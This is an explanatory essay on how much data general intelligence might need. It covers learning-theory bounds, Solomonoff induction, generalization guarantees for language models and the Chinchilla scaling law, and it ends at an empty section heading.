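# How much data general intelligence needs, and how much unstated information models can recover from existing data

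## What it means to bound the data and to find unstated information in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can learn and perform about the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Most current attempts to reach it start from language models, programs that pick up many abilities by learning to predict text. They learn from enormous amounts of data, but people have written a limited amount. This raises the question of whether any principled method can predict how much data a learner would need to reach AGI.

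Latent information is information that a dataset implies, alone or combined with others, but that no single item states. Any large collection of records has some. A learner that can recover it gets more from each page, and so may need fewer pages.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model contains a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network learns grammar this way, without anyone programming it in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns its own features, which are patterns in the data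 that help it predict.

The loss is the average error of these predictions. For a single token it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 1 bit. At 0.1% it is about 10 bits, and at 99% it is about 0.015 bits.

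Bits are the natural unit because prediction and compression are the same task. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains how arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor that uses almost exactly $-\log_2 p$ bits for a sequence to which the predictor assigns probability $p$. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token could therefore compress a 100,000-token novel to about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, provided that whoever decompresses it has the same model. No model gets the loss to zero, because some of what it must predict is close to random, such as a telephone number at its first mention and many choices of wording. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

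Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process. The model works through a huge body of text or other data, which supplies the correct answer for every token. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a reward for each attempt, but it is not told which action would have been correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the main difference from learning with labelled examples.

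The difference affects how data should be counted. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information from $k$ attempts at one prompt at $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the uncertainty in the reward. For yes-or-no rewards, that is at most $k$ bits. If a model makes eight attempts of 2,000 tokens each and succeeds about once in eight, it produces 16,000 tokens of training material, but the rewards carry only about 4.3 bits. Those bits are unusually free of noise because the reward separates what matters from what does not, whereas training a model to imitate a written solution gives as much weight to the author's incidental phrasing as to the reasoning. The International AI Safety Report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use, so a data requirement stated only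 in pretraining tokens would leave out a growing share of what gives current systems their abilities.

### Four kinds of bound

A guessing game shows what upper and lower bounds are. Someone has picked one of 1,024 people, and a player must find out who by asking yes-or-no questions. A player who halves the remaining candidates with each question always finishes in 10, so 10 is an upper bound on the number of questions needed. Nine answers can distinguish only $2^9 = 512$ cases, so any strategy needs at least 10 questions to guarantee success, which is a lower bound. A player who goes through the names one at a time may need 1,023 questions, but that doesn't show that the game requires that many.

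Let $n_A$ be the smallest amount of data a learner $A$ needs to reach some agreed standard, and let $n^*$ be the smallest $n_A$ among all possible learners. By definition $n^* \le n_A$ for every $A$, so results from a single learner can put an upper bound on $n^*$ but not a lower one.

| | For one learning method | For any possible method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound (this much suffices) | The method reaches the standard with this much data | Some method does; a single working example proves it |
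| Lower bound (less cannot suffice) | The method fails with less | Every method fails with less, including those nobody has invented; only a proof can establish it |

One success caps $n^*$ for good. A failure, however expensive, leaves $n^*$ where it was.

Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only case of general intelligence available for study. People learn from far less language than today's models do. Whether the data a person receives in childhood is a fair upper bound on what general intelligence needs depends on how one counts what evolution supplied beforehand.

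Published estimates of how much data AGI needs mostly concern one method, scaling up language models. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that scale alone would be enough, and guessed that models would have to grow by a factor of at least 10 to 100. He relied on a rule that training tokens grow in step with model size, so the data would grow by a similar factor. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Data, data, everywhere*, a podcast from before GPT-5, the speakers asked how much data it would take to "brute force" human-level generality. They extrapolated from rough estimates of 1 trillion tokens for GPT-3 and 10 trillion for GPT-4 to 100 trillion for the next model. Their calculation doesn't show that 100 trillion tokens would be enough for AGI, or that it is the minimum needed.

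The data requirement for one method can also be infinite even if $n^*$ is modest. Bakshi argues that scaling alone can never produce AGI, and if he is right, no amount of data would be enough for that method. His argument deserves limited weight because it is a preprint by a lawyer who reasons by analogy with the philosophy of science, and he describes the obstacles he lists as candidates.

Unless we restrict what the learner starts with, $n^*$ is trivially zero, because "any possible method" includes a learner that starts as a copy of a finished AGI and needs no data. Likewise, the game has a lower bound only because the player begins with 1,024 open possibilities; a player who already knew the answer would need no questions. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes a related point using the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that all algorithms do equally well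 when averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that a learner must assume something about data to learn from it at all. Any claim about how much data is required therefore depends on the learner's assumptions.

### Why the units do not convert

Researchers state data requirements in tokens, bits, examples or hours of experience, and no fixed exchange rate connects them.

A model can learn more from some tokens than from others. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a training method in which a model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies a training signal at each token, so an answer of $N$ tokens nominally gives $N$ signals. But the signals at two different tokens can change the weights in nearly the same way, and other changes reflect quirks of that one answer and do not recur in the next. The token count can therefore greatly overstate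 how much the model learns that it can reuse.

Bits measure surprise exactly, but they don't measure how much can be learned. A sequence of coin flips is as surprising as text can be, yet it doesn't help predict the next flip. Examples are an inconsistent unit because they range from a single label to a whole worked proof. To convert hours into tokens, Barak assumed that speech runs at 150 words, or about 200 tokens, a minute, which makes an hour of talk about 12,000 tokens. That count omits everything else the listener does during the hour, such as watching faces, handling objects and interrupting.

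Chollet counts only relevant information that is new to the particular learner. Suppose one learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a lesson, while another needs all hundred. The first learner's experience counts as ten steps, even if it receives the rest, and the second's counts as a hundred. This unit is sensible, but measuring it requires knowing the learner as well as the dataset.

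### How the definition of AGI changes the question

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled the existing definitions down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, defined as its rule for choosing an action given what has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its description. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit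 of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

The formula does not include training data, so two agents that behave alike get the same score even if one was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on a million. How much data an agent needs to reach a given score is therefore an empirical question.

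Speed of learning does affect the measure indirectly, because reward counts from the first interaction. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36, and the explorer catches up at cycle 640. Which agent is better depends on how soon the rewards have to come, and Legg and Hutter let the environments determine that. They also wrote that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows, so their view is closer to Chollet's than their formula suggests.

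For Chollet, efficiency is the definition itself. He holds that skill alone proves little, since a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can "buy" any level of it. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and each task contributes, schematically,

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} .$$

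Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond the simplest solution to the training cases. Priors are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant, novel information it receives afterwards, measured on the same scale. Suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and two systems each start with 200 of those bits. Both have priors of 0.2. A perfect learner needs to receive the other 800 bits only once, so its experience is 0.8. A slower learner needs much of the material repeated and receives 1,800 bits before it learns the solution, so its experience is 1.8. The denominator, priors plus experience, is therefore 1.0 for the first system and 2.0 for the second. With everything else equal, the first is twice as intelligent by this measure, though both end with the same skill.

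On this view, a system that matched people at everything would still fall short of human-level intelligence if it needed a hundred times their relevant experience to do so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, notes that Chollet's is hard to satisfy by adding training data. It also reports the main criticism, that the accompanying tests may measure aptitude for only one class of abstract puzzle.

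Neither formula yields a number for a real system, because both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. It also rejects Chollet's as inconsistent, because he admits that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. The charge of inconsistency seems unfair, since Chollet thinks absolute generality is the wrong goal and therefore ties his measure to a stated range of human tasks.

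The ARC-AGI series of tests is the practical stand-in for the efficiency view. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the latest test, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, and scores action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. To beat the test, a system has to match or better human efficiency on average. The score counts only moves made in the game and leaves out pretraining data, so even a perfect score would not show how much data is needed in total. Under Chollet's own formula, the pretraining would count as part of the system's priors.

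Other definitions fall in between. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats learning as one of several abilities and lists kinds of learning an AGI should have, such as forming concepts and learning by watching others. Barak found people using "AGI" for anything from passing an IQ test to replacing a large part of the workforce. A bound on the data needed for the first could differ by orders of magnitude from a bound for the second.

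### Three grades of latent information

The simplest kind of unstated information is a fact scattered over several documents. Suppose a staff list puts Maria's office in room 12, and a floor plan shows room 12 on the third floor. Neither document says that Maria's office is on the third floor, but anyone with both can work it out. The main task is to bring the documents together, and the risk is linking them wrongly, for instance by confusing two people named Maria.

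Unstated information also includes the consequences of stated premises. A sudoku's clues and rules determine every empty square, so a solver needs computation but no further observation of the world. In Shannon's sense, the solution contains no new information, because the clues and rules leave no uncertainty about it. Some consequences take a minute to derive and others take centuries, and any that depend on a false premise are unreliable.

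The last grade is a statistical regularity that nobody has noticed. Suppose a woman keeps a diary of her meals and headaches for three years. No single entry mentions a connection, but across the entries, headaches are twice as common on the day after red wine. Unlike the sudoku solution, the inference that wine causes her headaches may be wrong. The pattern could be chance, or she could drink wine on late nights, which could themselves cause the headaches.

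Regularities also raise a problem that more careful reading cannot solve, because many rules fit the same records. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, and that preference comes from the reader, since the four numbers fit both rules equally well.

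### Where the two questions meet

If reaching some standard takes $B$ bits of relevant information and a learner extracts $e$ bits from each item on average, the learner needs roughly $B/e$ items. Making the learner better at joining, deriving and noticing raises $e$, and doubling $e$ halves the number of items needed. The formula only shows how these quantities are related, because nobody knows $B$ for AGI and $e$ falls as a collection starts to repeat itself.

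For a given learner and dataset, though, researchers can measure something close to the total extracted. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose the following procedure. Let the model predict the label of each training example before it learns from that example, and add up the losses. Then subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of fresh examples:

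$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ at first sight and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new data. Give a model 100 examples with coin flips for labels. It loses 1 bit on each and would still lose 1 bit on each new one, so the sum is zero. Now give it 100 examples that all have the same label, one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. It loses 10 bits on the first and, if it catches on at once, nothing after that. The sum is 10 bits, all from a single example. Both datasets hold 100 examples, and the one with ten times as many bits in its labels taught the model nothing.

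The result depends on the training procedure and the model's starting state. Donoway and colleagues built the measure to distinguish fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) that teaches a new ability from fine-tuning that brings out one the model already had. The two cases can look identical before fine-tuning, because the model may fail at the task in both. Even if a few examples are enough to bring out a skill, learning it may still have required a lot of data, most of it during pretraining.

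## What learning theory can prove about the data required

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to prove lower bounds on the data any learner needs, and guarantees that a given amount is enough. Its basic theorems are secure, but they make assumptions about where the examples come from and what kind of rule the learner has to find, and AGI fits those assumptions badly.

### Picking a rule from a finite list

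Suppose a learner needs a rule for telling spam from ordinary email. It starts with a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which is correct. Someone draws $m$ emails independently from a fixed source and labels them correctly, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits them all. The goal is an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on new emails from the same source. Since the sample could happen to be unrepresentative, the theory allows a small probability $\delta$ of missing that goal. A learner that meets this standard is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and the following number of examples is enough:

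$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of emails fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ of these bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits every example is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

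With 1,024 hypotheses, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, 993 examples are enough. The player in the guessing game needed only 10 questions to find one of 1,024 people because they could choose questions that halved the field, whereas a random email may eliminate very few hypotheses. A list of hypotheses a million times longer needs 2,375 examples, only about 2.4 times as many, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the list's length.

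A second form of the bound uses the length of a rule's description. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with the data. If the correct rule has a description of $k$ bits, $(k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. The list of rules can now be infinite, because the learner never picks a rule with a description longer than $k$ bits, and at most $2^k$ rules have descriptions that short.

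Both forms assume that some hypothesis is exactly right. If none is, the data requirement grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Keeping every hypothesis's true error within $\varepsilon$ of its error on the sample takes $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 percentage point, this is 50 times the earlier number.

### VC dimension

Many simple families of rules are infinite. "Sound the alarm above temperature $c$" is a different rule for every value of $c$, so $\ln|H|$ is infinite and the first formula gives no finite answer. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the number of rules with a measure of the family's flexibility. A family shatters a set of points if it contains a rule that produces each possible yes-or-no labelling of those points. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

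The alarm rules have a VC dimension of 1. A single temperature can get either label, depending on $c$, but no value of $c$ sounds the alarm at 20 degrees and not at 30. Rules of the form "yes between $a$ and $b$" have a VC dimension of 2, because they can give any two points any combination of labels but can't label three points, taken in increasing order, yes, no, yes.

For yes-or-no rules, a family is PAC learnable exactly when $d$ is finite, and the number of examples needed is then on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) stress in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* that this theorem covers arbitrary probability distributions and learners of arbitrary complexity. The theorem also includes a lower bound. When a family shatters $d$ points, knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the rest, so neither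 ingenuity nor computing power can replace the missing examples.

This lower bound applies to the hardest source and the hardest target rule in the family. An easier target may require far less data. The bound also depends on the choice of family, and nobody knows which family contains a rule for general intelligence and little else. Large neural networks form such flexible families that the matching upper bounds are useless. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds on their error rates often exceed 100%. The networks work anyway, so the worst case is evidently a poor guide to the problems they face.

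### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why a learner can't avoid choosing a family by allowing every possible rule. Suppose each input consists of 30 yes-or-no features, which makes about a billion possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct labels for half of them. If all labellings are equally likely, the labels it has seen give no information about the others. It will get half of those others wrong on average, so its error rate over all inputs averages 25%. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average, so for every learner there is a labelling on which it is still wrong at least a quarter of the time after half a billion examples.

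With 60 features, the same argument applies to a learner that has seen nearly $6 \times 10^{17}$ examples. With infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number of examples is enough. For example, the family of all yes-or-no labellings of the natural numbers is not PAC learnable (Ben-David et al., 2017 preprint).

No amount of data guarantees learning in every possible world. AGI only has to work in our world, which is far more regular than a random labelling, so this isn't evidence against AGI. But any theorem about how much data AGI needs must rest on an assumption that rules out most conceivable worlds. Learning theory can prove what follows from this assumption, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

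### A worked example with a genome and a large model

As an illustration only, suppose some string as long as the human genome, run as a program, were a general intelligence. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, counts the genome as 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits. The list of candidates would then have $2^{6\times10^9}$ entries, so $\ln|H|$ would be about $4.2 \times 10^9$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound gives about $4 \times 10^{11}$ examples. Cutting the failure probability $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,100 examples.

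The same calculation works for a model with 5 trillion weights stored at 16 bits each, and for a much smaller string. Franz quotes Berglas's rough estimate of 11 kilobytes, which is based on a guess about what share of human DNA both bears on intelligence and differs from a chimpanzee's.

| String treated as the hypothesis | Length in bits | Examples that suffice at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
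| Berglas's human–chimpanzee difference | $9 \times 10^4$ | $6 \times 10^6$ |
| Human genome | $6 \times 10^9$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 5 trillion weights at 16 bits | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{15}$ |

The largest answer is almost a billion times the smallest, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one string over another. The genome figure is smaller than the number of tokens in many training sets, but that doesn't imply that people have already collected enough data for AGI.

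A genome encodes a learner, not what an adult knows, while the theorem treats the string as a finished rule that turns each input into an answer. A newborn has the full genome but can't answer exam questions. If the theorem were applied to the genome as a learner, each "example" would have to be an entire course of learning with a test at the end, so the bound would be 400 billion upbringings. (How much prior knowledge a genome stores is a separate question.) A trained model's weights do include what it has learned, but nothing shows that 5 trillion of them are enough for AGI, or that a much shorter string wouldn't be enough.

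The examples are not independent, either. Sentences in a book depend on one another, and a hundred copies of a news story add little information beyond the first. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, explain that a bound for independent examples has to treat each document as one example. Modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so counted this way, their training data is far less than the formula requires.

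Besides independence, the bound assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training examples. Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of model on problems that break down into subproblems. One kind read all the working so far, while the other read only the part belonging to the current subproblem. On new problems from the training source, the first kind needed more examples but eventually caught up. On problems whose working was modestly longer than in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the second kind stayed accurate. A model that sees all the working can learn a shortcut, such as copying an intermediate result that happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data. Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can do perfectly on the training source and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone. The bound doesn't cover the unfamiliar situations an AGI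 would have to cope with.

General intelligence also involves many tasks rather than one fixed task. A system with an average error of 1% across a thousand equally common tasks could fail completely at ten of them. If those ten include learning a new language or noticing its own mistakes, most people would hesitate to call the system general.

Even if all these assumptions held, the figures would only be upper bounds, so AGI might need much less data. They also require a learner with unlimited computing power that can find a fitting string among $2^{6\times10^9}$ candidates.

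### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that avoids both choosing a narrow family and running into the no-free-lunch theorem. It considers every computable source of data but weights them unequally. A source $\nu$ starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with the preference for the simplest theory, which is associated with William of Ockham.

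Suppose the true source $\mu$ produces a sequence of bits. At step $t$, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let $\xi_t$ be the probability the predictor assigns. Solomonoff's theorem is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

up to a constant that depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. The only assumption about the source is that a program can compute its probabilities. The bits may depend on one another in any way, so the theorem does without the independence that the PAC bounds require.

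Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a short proof. The mixture includes the true source $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so it assigns every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability. The predictor's expected total loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ nats, however long the sequence. At each step, the expected extra loss is at least twice the squared error. Adding up the steps and halving gives the theorem.

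If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the predictor's total squared error is at most about 347, even over an infinite sequence, so it can be off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 34,700 steps on average. For a source with no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is on the order of the source's complexity, $K(\mu)$, according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

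Hutter noticed that the original result leaves a gap, because a small squared error at each step still allows infinitely many wrong guesses, even where a predictor that knew the source would make only finitely many. He closed the gap by proving that if the informed predictor is expected to make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's is expected to make fewer than $H + \sqrt{2EH}$ more, where $H$ is at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For the 1,000-bit source and a million unavoidable errors, that is fewer than 38,000 extra errors, or under 4%.

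This is the closest thing in learning theory to a universal bound, but it doesn't yield a data requirement for AGI because it limits the total error without limiting when the errors occur. For example, a very short program can output a trillion zeros and then start alternating between ones and zeros. After the trillion zeros, the predictor will assign almost all its probability to another zero, and it will be wrong. So we can't use the bound to calculate how many observations the predictor needs before it becomes reliable.

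Nobody can calculate the total either. Finding a program that reproduces the source shows that $K(\mu)$ is no larger than that program's length. To show that no shorter program exists, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a running program will ever stop. The predictor's probabilities have the same problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explains that one can approximate them from below by running more programs for longer, but can never learn how close the approximation is. If our world is computable, its complexity and the bound for an ideal predictor are both finite, but there is no method for finding out whether that complexity is a thousand or $10^{100}$.

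### When the axioms do not settle whether something is learnable

For yes-or-no rules, the VC dimension determines whether any finite amount of data is enough. *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) showed that no similar test works for learning problems in general. Its motivating example is choosing the advertisement whose target audience visits a website most often, without knowing in advance who will visit. In the abstract version, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a random sample and must name a finite set of points that contains at least two thirds of the probability. The question is whether any learner can do this reliably with a sample size fixed in advance.

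They proved that this is equivalent to a compression game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob only some of them, up to an agreed maximum. Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, Alice can send her largest number and Bob can reply with every whole number up to it. That doesn't work for points between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any given point. The players have a winning strategy there only if finitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute that, so they can't settle whether the learning problem is solvable.

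The result is much narrower than its title suggests. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, points out that the learners are arbitrary mathematical functions, which need not correspond to any procedure. If the learner must be a reasonably well-behaved (Borel measurable) function, none exists, and he suggests that the title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible", where EMX is the name of the learning problem. He also notes that the set-theoretic difficulty disappears if fractions replace the real numbers, because fractions can be numbered one by one. Every file a computer could store can be numbered in the same way. The 2017 preprint concedes that the case may not arise in practice. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, also thought the result might have no practical importance, though he took it as a warning to be careful with new models of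 learning.

A newer result comes closer to ordinary classification, with similar restrictions. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study learners that see only positive examples, as when medical records list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely certify that someone is free of it. They construct a family with a VC dimension of only 2 for which ZFC can't settle whether a learner exists, if the learner must choose its answer from within the family and can't use randomness. A learner that can use randomness provably succeeds, and whenever the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, ZFC provides a test for learnability.

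These results concern what the axioms can prove. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, reserves the word "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer in finite time. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that this kind of limit affects even standard yes-or-no classification. No program can take a description of any family of rules and always report correctly whether the family is learnable. This has more bearing on AGI, because it rules out a general program for calculating data requirements. Mathematicians can still prove bounds for particular families, as they have done for many.

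### Guarantees for actual language models

Other work bounds how much worse a trained model could do on new data than on its training data. For years these bounds were vacuous, meaning that the loss they guaranteed was no better than random guessing would achieve. Researchers obtained useful bounds by applying the description-length idea again. If a model fits its training data well and compresses to a file that is small relative to the amount of data, it can't have memorised much of that data.

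*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Stored at 2 bits per weight, that model takes up 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits per token. Earlier bounds counted each document as one example and were non-vacuous only for versions of GPT-2, an early language model, compressed so severely that their output was ungrammatical. Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on those before it.

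Counting tokens changes what the bound guarantees. Suppose a training document contains "She opened the door and saw", followed by "her brother". The bound covers how well the model would predict a newly drawn continuation of the same opening. It doesn't cover openings that weren't in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative, because most contexts allow many continuations. They found that an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. That is weak support, since the comparison covers a few sizes of one model, and bigger models tend to do better on almost any measure. They also found that as a model is compressed further, it loses memorised facts faster than the ability to recognise structured patterns. This finding is more useful here because it suggests that the patterns take up less of the model's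 file.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With their typical figures, including 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 nats above the training loss. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. The actual gap between training loss and loss on new tokens is extremely small, so most of the 1.8 nats comes from the looseness of the proof. In tests on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, they found that the bound improves with size even at a constant ratio of tokens to weights. Larger models have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when compressed.

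In the same formula, raising the ratio from 20 to 200 tokens per weight, with the other typical figures unchanged, cuts the guaranteed gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.4. The formula doesn't show how low the training loss would be or what the model would be able to do.

The guarantee from Finzi and colleagues applies only to a compressed copy of the model whose predictions they blended slightly with random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out the same limitation in the LLaMA2 result, which holds for the 2-bit version but not necessarily for the original.

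Later bounds use other measures of complexity. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* counts the internal features a model actively uses instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, it guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, which is barely non-vacuous because random guessing gives 15.62. The measured loss is 7.37. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such guarantees to reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers.

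None of these bounds can predict how much data AGI needs, because each takes the training loss as an input, and measuring that loss requires training the model. Even a perfect guarantee about the loss would not establish which loss, if any, corresponds to general intelligence.

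## Estimating the data required by extrapolating scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers fit the formula to many small models and extrapolate to models that nobody has trained. They can also solve it for the amount of data needed to reach a target loss. If we knew which loss corresponds to general intelligence, we could use a scaling law to estimate the data required.

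### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens, most of which the model sees only once. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with $N$ weights predicts worse than an ideal one. The third is the penalty for training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps.

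The exponents determine how quickly the penalties shrink. Halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much data with $\beta = 0.28$, but would take four times as much with $\beta = 0.5$. That is the highest value allowed for this kind of training by the theory Hoffmann and colleagues cited. They wrote that researchers should try to raise both exponents with future training methods.

| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
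| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the 2022 figures. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. Printing 0.2849 as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues had also mistakenly averaged the errors over their models instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made the fitting program stop too early. Stopping early also explained their confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have required about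 600,000 training runs.

The law gets its nickname from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the unrounded 2022 constants, the law predicts a loss of $1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92$ nats per token for this model. With the refit constants, it predicts $1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.97$. The totals differ by less than 3%, but the data penalty, the last term in each sum, is about half as large in the refit.

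After the correction, the law still gives good practical advice on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per weight, which agrees with two other methods in the 2022 paper, while the faulty fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and also found the advice robust. However, estimating the data needed for AGI requires an accurate value of $E$ and accurate predictions far beyond the data, and good advice on dividing computation requires neither.

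### What has replaced the original fit

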